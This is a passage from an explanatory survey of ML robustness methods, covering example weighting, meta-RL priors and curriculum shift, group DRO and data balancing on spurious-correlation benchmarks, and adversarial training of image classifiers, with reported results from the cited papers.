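Weights improved accuracy only with the new loss. The best combination beat unweighted training with the standard loss by about three points on each dataset. On the photos, Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy on the worst of four groups, defined by hair color and gender. The standard loss gave 43.1%, with or without the usual weights, and a tuned version of the new loss gave 53.3%. Discarding photos from the larger groups instead helped more, giving 72.1%, although this figure varied a lot between runs.

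### Training that the theorem does not cover

The results of Zhai and colleagues require a fixed set of examples, a model that can fit all of them, and enough training to do so. Early stopping and strong regularization break the last condition. So does single-pass training, because each example is used only once and the model cannot be trained on it repeatedly until the loss reaches zero. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions affect its data, rewards can be random, and a simulator can keep supplying new tasks, so there is no fixed set of answers to fit.

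The weights also matter if the input doesn't determine the answer. Suppose the same input occurs ten times in training, nine times with target 0 and once with target 1. No model can fit all ten examples, however large it is. With equal weights, the squared loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.1. If the trainer gives the example with target 1 nine times the weight of each other example, the loss is lowest at 0.5.

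The weights have a lasting effect when the model keeps encountering situations that look the same but turn out differently, which happens all the time to an agent that has to work out what task it is facing. Random errors in the labels are not enough. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in their animal images, the weights still made little difference in the end, because each image came with only one label and the network could memorize the wrong ones.

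### Training frequencies as expectations

In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), an agent trains over many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, which it must identify from experience. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, analyze agents that do this with a memory. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task at random, without telling the agent which one it is.
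2. Reset the agent's memory.
3. Let the agent observe and act for a number of steps, and record its loss.
4. After a batch of such episodes, adjust the network to lower the average loss.

Many tasks can produce the same observations, so the agent can't tailor its response to each task. The response with the lowest average loss weights each task that fits the observations by how often that task produced them in training. This is the same as applying Bayes' rule with the training frequencies as the prior (the probabilities before any evidence), though nobody has to program the rule. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the agent adapts only through its memory.

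For example, suppose a network learns to predict coin tosses, where each coin's chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in t tosses, the best prediction for the probability that the next toss lands heads is (h + 1)/(t + 2), or 2/3 after one toss that lands heads. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on such coins, its memory states formed much the same pattern as a table of the counts of heads and tails.

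In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two uncertain rewards. They picked tasks for which the best possible strategy can be calculated. In ten training runs per task, the networks learned to behave almost exactly like that strategy. Other experiments have shown that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can also reach it, according to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025). Mikulik and colleagues note that in more complex tasks, the network may lack the capacity for the best strategy, or training may fail to find it.

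Oversampling changes the prior. Suppose that 5% of tasks in actual use contain a hazard, and that a warning sign is twice as likely when the hazard is present. The odds of a hazard start at 5 to 95, and one sign doubles them to 10 to 95, a probability of 9.5%. If the trainer raises the hazard's frequency to 50% in training, the odds start at 1 to 1, and one sign doubles them to 2 to 1, or 67%. The table extends this calculation to more signs, each independent of the others.

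| Warning signs seen | Probability if 5% of training tasks had the hazard | Probability if 50% did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 67% |
| 5 | 63% | 97% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |

Oversampling multiplies the odds by 19 in every row. This changes the agent's behavior a lot when evidence is scarce, but hardly at all when it is plentiful.

Suppose going slowly always loses 1 point, while going fast loses 10 if there is a hazard and none otherwise. Going slowly is then better when the probability of a hazard is above 10%. An agent trained at the real frequency goes fast until it sees a second warning sign. An agent trained on the 50% mix starts out slow. If a reassuring sign is half as likely when there is a hazard as when there isn't, this agent speeds up only after seeing four.

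In actual use, before the agent has any evidence, going fast has an average loss of 0.5 and going slowly has a loss of 1. In tasks with the hazard, going fast has a loss of 10 and going slowly has a loss of 1. The cautious agent is therefore worse on average but much better in the worst case. It is the right agent for minimizing CVaR at α = 0.1, which allows tasks to become up to ten times as common and so can raise the hazard's frequency from 5% to 50%. But it is the wrong agent if the developer oversampled the hazard only to give it more practice.

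### Practicing on hazards without expecting them

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift, where a curriculum is a rule that chooses training tasks as the agent learns. In their example, a self-driving car practices mostly on icy roads. Ice is hard to see in advance, so the car may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather.

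They show that the shift does no harm whenever the agent's observations already show which task it is in, provided every task met in use also occurs in training. The shift can change the best action only when something relevant stays hidden. If the ice were plainly visible, a car could learn to drive slowly on ice and normally elsewhere, whatever the training mix.

In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one of the two earns a reward, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct in 70% of tasks and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in 30% and gives 10, so always choosing the banana earns more on average (3 versus 2.1). One agent was trained with a curriculum that favors tasks with high regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's own. This curriculum kept changing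 how often each fruit was correct, and the agent did worse than one trained at the real frequencies. A third agent, trained with the curriculum controlling only the rooms and the fruit left at its real frequencies, did better than both.

But this simple fix would rule out extra practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed a method that lets the curriculum choose any task but corrects what the agent learns from it. At each step, the trainer does the following:

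1. Take everything the agent has observed so far in the chosen task.
2. Calculate how likely each hidden condition would be, given these observations, if tasks came up at their real frequencies.
3. Draw a condition from those probabilities and simulate the agent's next action under it.
4. Update the agent on the simulated result instead of the actual one.

In the earlier example, an agent that has seen one warning sign would then learn from a simulated hazard 9.5% of the time, even if half the training tasks contained one. The agent still practices in situations that are rare in use. Jiang and colleagues prove that if training finds the best policy for these corrected updates, that policy is also best at the real frequencies, after any observations that occurred in training. The method requires knowing the real frequencies and having a simulator that the trainer can reset to a chosen state.

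The test used a racing game in which invisible ice covered an average of one tile in 16 under normal conditions. The agents trained on simpler tracks and then drove on Formula 1 circuits. The table shows their average scores.

| Training | Normal ice | 20% ice | 40% ice | 60% ice | 80% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies, no curriculum | 581 | 332 | 95 | −76 | −131 |
| Uncorrected curriculum | 543 | 323 | 43 | −115 | −151 |
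| Curriculum with ice at real frequencies | 618 | 363 | 75 | −79 | −139 |
| Corrected curriculum | 616 | 393 | 195 | −1 | −111 |

The corrected curriculum scored best on icy tracks and lost almost nothing in normal conditions. The uncorrected one scored worst in every column. It gave the agent less ice than the other methods did, so too much caution about ice doesn't explain the result. It chose tasks by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. Regret could be larger on ice-free tracks because they allow higher scores, so the curriculum chose them more often. The experiment shows that a shifted mix can do harm and that choosing tasks by regret doesn't always mean choosing the dangerous ones, but it doesn't demonstrate the overcautious driver of the original example.

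### Altering the training on purpose

A developer may want the agent to be more cautious than the real frequencies warrant. Ortega and colleagues suggested that changing the task frequencies according to the agent's performance would produce risk-sensitive agents. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, do something similar but change the outcomes within each task.

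After each action, the simulator draws several possible next states, and the trainer selects one at random with a bias that depends on how highly the agent itself values each state. To make the agent averse to risk, the trainer favors the states it values least. In the mathematical version, the probability of each outcome is multiplied by e^(βV), where V is the agent's value for that outcome, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Grau-Moya and colleagues show that the agent then values an action at approximately

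mean + β × variance,

so a negative β makes it averse to risk and a positive β makes it seek risk.

A fair bet that pays +1 or −1 has a 50% chance of winning. With β = −0.5, that chance falls to about 27% in training, so the bet loses 0.46 on average, close to the formula's −0.5. A guaranteed payoff has no variance, so its value doesn't change. An agent trained this way therefore prefers a guaranteed payoff of 0 to the bet, and it would turn down any version of the bet with a real average gain below 0.46. In their decision-making experiments, agents trained with altered outcomes became sensitive to risk.

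This caution depends on the spread of outcomes, whereas oversampling a particular hazard makes the agent cautious about that hazard. Both leave the agent with expectations that are wrong for actual use. Its value estimates will therefore be wrong as forecasts, even if the agent behaves exactly as the developer intended.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also describe a way to make an agent cautious in unfamiliar situations, where training frequencies are a poor guide. They train several agents separately on the same familiar tasks. The agents' value estimates are similar on those tasks but tend to differ on new ones. Another agent then trains on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, using only these estimates to choose its actions. If disagreement between the estimates usually coincided with low payoffs in training, this agent learns to be careful whenever the estimates disagree, including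 in situations that none of the agents has seen before.

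## Experiments on classifiers with known groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification tasks, each with a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the answer for most training examples without being the reason for it. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model can do well by relying mostly on the background, but it will then tend to misclassify a duck in a forest.

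Each combination of a label and the misleading attribute forms a group, so Waterbirds has four.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation |

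In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the second sentence contradicts the first in 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "never", and in 30% of the others. These percentages come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which later reran the experiments with simpler methods.

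Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, the image network ResNet-50 and BERT. They knew each example's group during training but did not give it to the models at test time.

### Group DRO with and without strong regularization

With the usual settings, training continued until the models got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data for these models and for models trained with two kinds of stronger regularization.

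| Regularization | Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Usual | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Usual | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

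On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO made almost no difference until regularization kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly, as the theory of vanishing weights would suggest. Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO did 17 points better on the worst group even though the models trained with and without it both fit the training data perfectly.

Regularization alone lowered accuracy on the worst group in both image datasets. The strong penalty was 1,000 times the usual one on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds, so the models could no longer memorize the exceptions, and average-loss training fit the small groups poorly. On CelebA it got only 40% of the worst group's training examples right, while group DRO got 93%. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, but stopping after three passes through the data did.

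Sagawa and colleagues then tuned each method separately, trying several penalties and stopping times and keeping the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (data held out for choosing settings). They also added equal-group sampling, which draws from every group equally often.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Average-loss training | Equal-group sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
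| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. The 3.5-point drop, on Waterbirds, more than doubled the average error rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so the drop on Waterbirds would be smaller if birds in unusual places were more common in use than in training.

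### Why equal-group sampling fell short on MultiNLI

The amount of oversampling doesn't explain the difference between the datasets. Equal-group sampling draws each example of the smallest group about 21 times as often as uniform sampling does on Waterbirds, 29 times on CelebA and 23 times on MultiNLI.

A better explanation is that the misleading attribute, a negation word in the second sentence, is rare in MultiNLI. Only 7% of the pairs have one, but those pairs make up three of the six groups, so equal-group sampling gives them half of the draws. Many of those draws are contradictions with a negation, which ordinary training already handles well. Sagawa and colleagues observed that the model fit the rarest group extremely closely at the expense of the others. Group DRO, by contrast, can reduce a group's weight once other groups have higher losses.

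Idrissi and colleagues similarly argue that negation words help with so few pairs that an ordinary model still has to learn other features. They say balancing the groups removes this mild correlation but also limits how much the model learns from the rest of the data, and the two effects cancel out.

Equal-group sampling fell only 1.6 points short of average-loss training, about one standard deviation, and the shortfall did not recur when Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. Equal-group sampling then reached 69.6% on the worst group, against 67.6% for average-loss training. Group DRO reached 78.0%, so its large advantage on MultiNLI persisted.

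### Correcting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO was 15.4 points less accurate on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point less accurate for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tested their correction for group size, C/√n.

The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy hardly changed on CelebA but fell from 96.6% to 93.7% on Waterbirds. Most of group DRO's loss of average accuracy on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from the correction. Without it, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was already 21 points higher than that of tuned average-loss training, and its average accuracy was 0.4 points lower.

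Setting C = 2 gave the best worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set. It adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. With C = 4, these additions grow to 0.53 and 0.07, so the two groups' adjusted losses are equal when the landbirds' actual loss is 0.47 higher. This overcompensated, improving the small groups further but making the large ones worse.

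### Simple balancing

To test whether group DRO was needed, Idrissi and colleagues compared it with equal-group sampling and with an even simpler method, which discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments and the misleading attribute is any mention of certain identities, such as a religion. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

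| Dataset | Average-loss training | Equal-group sampling | Discarding examples | Group DRO | Data left after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% | 5% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% | 3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% | 4% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% | 19% |

Except on MultiNLI, the three methods that use group labels were statistically indistinguishable. On Waterbirds, a classifier trained on 224 images matched one trained with group DRO on all 4,795. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data make poor use of it.

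Average-loss training also did much better here than in the original study. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 79.7% instead of 47.8%, and group DRO's advantage shrank from 41 points to 7. Idrissi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size, which may account for much of the difference. The large gains in the original study therefore depend partly on a weak baseline.

Discarding examples also depended less on strong regularization and early stopping. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 12 for equal-group sampling and 10 for group DRO. This fits the earlier finding that removing examples has a lasting effect on a network, whereas reweighting them may not.

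Other forms of regularization can also make the weights matter. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example by capping its gradient and adding noise. On CelebA, equal-group sampling reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group with private training, compared with 82.4% with an ordinary weight penalty. Adding equal-group sampling to private training narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 points and lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points. On a dataset of wildlife photographs with a very small minority group, overall accuracy fell much more.

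A trainer without group labels can still balance the classes, for example by drawing blond and non-blond people equally often. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training until it was no better than without balancing, whether they oversampled the rare class or reweighted it. They think the models overfit the few examples in the smallest group, such as the blond men, because those examples came up so often. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

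Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse but hurt performance on Waterbirds. Landbirds are the larger class in that dataset, and cutting them to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding some of the larger class and oversampling the smaller one to make up the remaining difference.

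### Retraining only the last layer

A model may fail on a hard group because it never learned the relevant features, or because it learned them but relies on other features instead. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) examined this by testing ordinary Waterbirds models on the same birds against a plain gray background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a model trained without any birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both kinds of model could recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

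Only the last layer of the network may then need to change, because it combines the features into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the whole network with the ordinary average loss.
2. Remove its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Take a small set of held-out examples and discard some of them so that all groups are the same size.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unneeded features to zero.
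5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the resulting layers.

The next table compares this with average-loss training. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
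| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

The worst-group results are close to those of group DRO, except, again, on MultiNLI, and retraining one layer takes far less computation. But the comparison on Waterbirds somewhat favors the new method, because it retrains on validation images that group DRO used only to choose its settings. The Waterbirds validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so it contains well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

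The method cannot recover features that the network failed to learn or has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues used artificial images that paired a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck. They could not recover the vehicle well if the digit had predicted the answer perfectly in training. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes lose important attributes before the last layer. They trained a new classifier on features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

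### When the groups are unknown

Labeling the group of every training example is expensive, so Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's mistakes instead. They train an ordinary model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second model on data in which those examples appear several times. In their tests, this oversampling greatly improved worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy.

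| Dataset | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Average, average-loss training | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

The first model's mistakes were a crude but useful guide to the groups. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, although these made up only 19% of the mistakes. When Liu and colleagues replaced each mistake with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The benefit apparently came from extra training on the right groups rather than on the particular examples the first model misclassified.

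Continually updating the list of hard examples worked less well. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the mistakes every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they did so every 50 passes. Minimizing CVaR over individual examples, which changes the emphasized examples at every step, gave 75.9%. On CelebA, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy to 64.4%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. The worst examples at any moment often came from outside the worst group.

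Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. However, a small labeled set of 119 validation images was enough to reach 86.9% on Waterbirds.

Idrissi and colleagues could not reproduce the large gains. Across the four datasets, average accuracy on the worst group was 74.1% for Just Train Twice, 73.5% for ordinary training, and 76.2% for equal-class sampling, which also uses no group labels in training. They too found that group labels were more important for choosing a model than for training it. Every method lost at least 10 points when the validation data had no group labels.

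Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. When they chose the point to stop training by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy was on average only 1.8 points lower than with the best possible choice. It was 15 points lower when they chose by overall accuracy.

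They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, a drawback that may not show up in average accuracy. Precision is the share of a model's answers of a given kind that are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 men are blond. One model identifies 10 of them and wrongly calls 5 other men blond. Another identifies 18 but wrongly calls 50 other men blond. Accuracy on blond men rises from 50% to 90%, while the precision of the answer "blond" falls from 67% to 26%. In medical diagnosis, this would mean many more false alarms.

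### Newer pretrained models

Most of these results come from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are now old and small. Later evidence suggests that a better starting model reduces the problem. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the pretraining data became larger and more diverse. LaBonte and colleagues, who also tested the newer image networks ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin, found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes.

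Research on new methods still relies largely on older models. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses ResNet-50 and BERT for its main experiments and adds a vision transformer as a check. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also uses ResNet-50 and BERT, and describes group DRO with early stopping as the most competitive version of that method.

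Other researchers study CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers are, and that larger versions do better. But the problem persists, and *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) still uses worst-group accuracy to examine the effects of dropping parts of the image to reduce the computation CLIP needs. These findings concern the robustness of CLIP itself, so they don't show how much group DRO would add to a current model, and the gains on ResNet-50 and BERT are a poor guide to how large that improvement would be.

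### Groups not named in training

Group DRO can help a group that nobody named if the named groups overlap with it enough. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without giving the algorithm gender labels. They instead used a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and four distractors, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm was given those groups and 37.8% for average-loss training.

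The gains do not extend as well to places or sources missing from the training data. *WILDS* (2020) compares methods on ten datasets with realistic differences between training and use. On CivilComments, where the test groups also occur in training, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On each of the other nine, which include tests on new hospitals, wildlife cameras and code repositories, it scored below average-loss training, although some of the differences were within the noise. One of the largest drops was on the wildlife photographs, where the score fell from 31.0 to 23.9.

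Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting their datasets according to what changes between training and use. They retrained only the classifier on balanced data, using classes as the groups when they had no group labels. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 points for rare classes. It did not improve accuracy for rare attributes, such as an uncommon background that does not predict the label. When the test data contained attributes missing from training, accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Balancing the training of the earlier layers raised accuracy by 1.1 points for rare attributes but did not help with missing ones.

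A group may stay hard to classify even with plenty of training data. *WILDS* also examines records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models that predicted whether a pedestrian had a weapon did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training that focused on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the gap. The likely reason is that the data for those groups is noisier, perhaps because of biased policing, and more training on the same records cannot correct the noise.

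The attribute used to define the groups may also be the wrong one. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reexamined a benchmark of animal photographs and found that CLIP's mistakes came from differences in viewpoint and scale, and from confusion between similar species. The mistakes had been attributed mainly to unusual backgrounds. A trainer who balanced only the backgrounds would have left the actual causes in place.

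## Experiments on adversarial training of image classifiers

Adversarial training alters the training images themselves, whereas group DRO and equal-group sampling only change how much each image counts. Before each update, an algorithm looks for a small change to each image that makes the current model misclassify it, and the model then learns from the changed image with its original label. A change too small for a person to notice can cause errors in a classifier that gets nearly all ordinary photographs right.

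Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is its accuracy when an attacker may alter each image within a fixed limit.

### The inner and outer steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the alteration that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss low on the altered images. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each update works as follows:

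1. Take a batch of training images and shift every color value by a random amount within the limit.
2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each value would increase the model's loss, and move the value by 2 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each value has had seven moves.
5. Update the model's parameters on the altered images.

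The search in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs seven extra gradient computations per update, so training takes several times as long.

Unlike oversampling, adversarial training uses each image as often as standard training does, but it replaces the image with the hardest altered version a search can find. Basic adversarial training therefore leaves out the ordinary cases, which are the unaltered images.

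Mądry and colleagues' network reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, compared with about 1% for a similar network with ordinary training.

Robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for errors. One adversarially trained network classified 56.1% of images correctly against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against 20 steps. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

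Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained a small network against PGD, it gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training had made it accurate. This fits the theory that emphasizing hard cases does the most harm when the model has too little capacity to handle every case.

### A task in which the two accuracies conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p and equals its negative otherwise. Each example also has many weak features, which are random numbers with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

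Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, so a classifier should rely on the weak features to maximize clean accuracy.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when it is −1. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

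Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 0.01 × 19 = 19%. On clean data, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. In those cases it disagrees with the weak features, and a classifier that follows it makes a mistake. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes in only 1% of all cases, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements.

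Under attack, the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, but the weak features contradict it whenever it is right. These disagreements look exactly like the ones in clean data, so the classifier again follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, which contributes at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% to its accuracy under attack. In the remaining 5% of attacked cases, all the features point to the wrong label. A classifier could get these right only by predicting the opposite of what every feature indicates, which would add far more mistakes on clean data than it would remove under attack.

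Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. The limit is 95% at 95% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both measures.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the attacker. They altered either all the training images or only half of each batch. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 92.2%.

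| Largest change per color value | Clean accuracy, half altered | Clean accuracy, all altered | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, half altered | Robust accuracy, all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

Training against a stronger attacker reduced clean accuracy more. Putting unaltered images back into the batches recovered some of that loss but lowered robust accuracy. At the limit of 8, clean accuracy rose by about five points and robust accuracy fell by about four.

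### Choosing a balance with TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of images that the model gets right but that an attacker could push across the boundary between classes. If a model gets 10% of clean images wrong and an attacker can flip another 35%, the robust error is 45%.

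The loss in their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much the model's prediction changes between the clean image and an altered one, and the inner step looks for the alteration that changes the prediction most. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results as Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on the second term.

| Weight on the second term | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
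|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

At higher values, each point of robust accuracy gained came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 raised robust accuracy by 15 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4, while going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25.

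TRADES lets a developer choose a point on this curve. But the curve comes from one network and one training set, so it doesn't show whether the conflict lies in the images themselves, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task, or in what the network could learn from them.

### How much of the cost comes from limited data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubt that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for natural images, because human vision is both accurate and robust to alterations that people don't notice. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore.

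Raghunathan and colleagues show that extra training examples can make a model worse even when their labels are correct and a perfect model exists. For example, suppose a linear model's correct parameters are (4, 0, 1) and its only training example has input (0, 0, 1) and target 1. Many parameter settings fit this example, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding a second example with input (1, 1, 0) and its correct target, 4, changes the smallest setting that fits the data to (2, 2, 1). The first parameter is now closer to its correct value, but the second, which was correct before, is now wrong.

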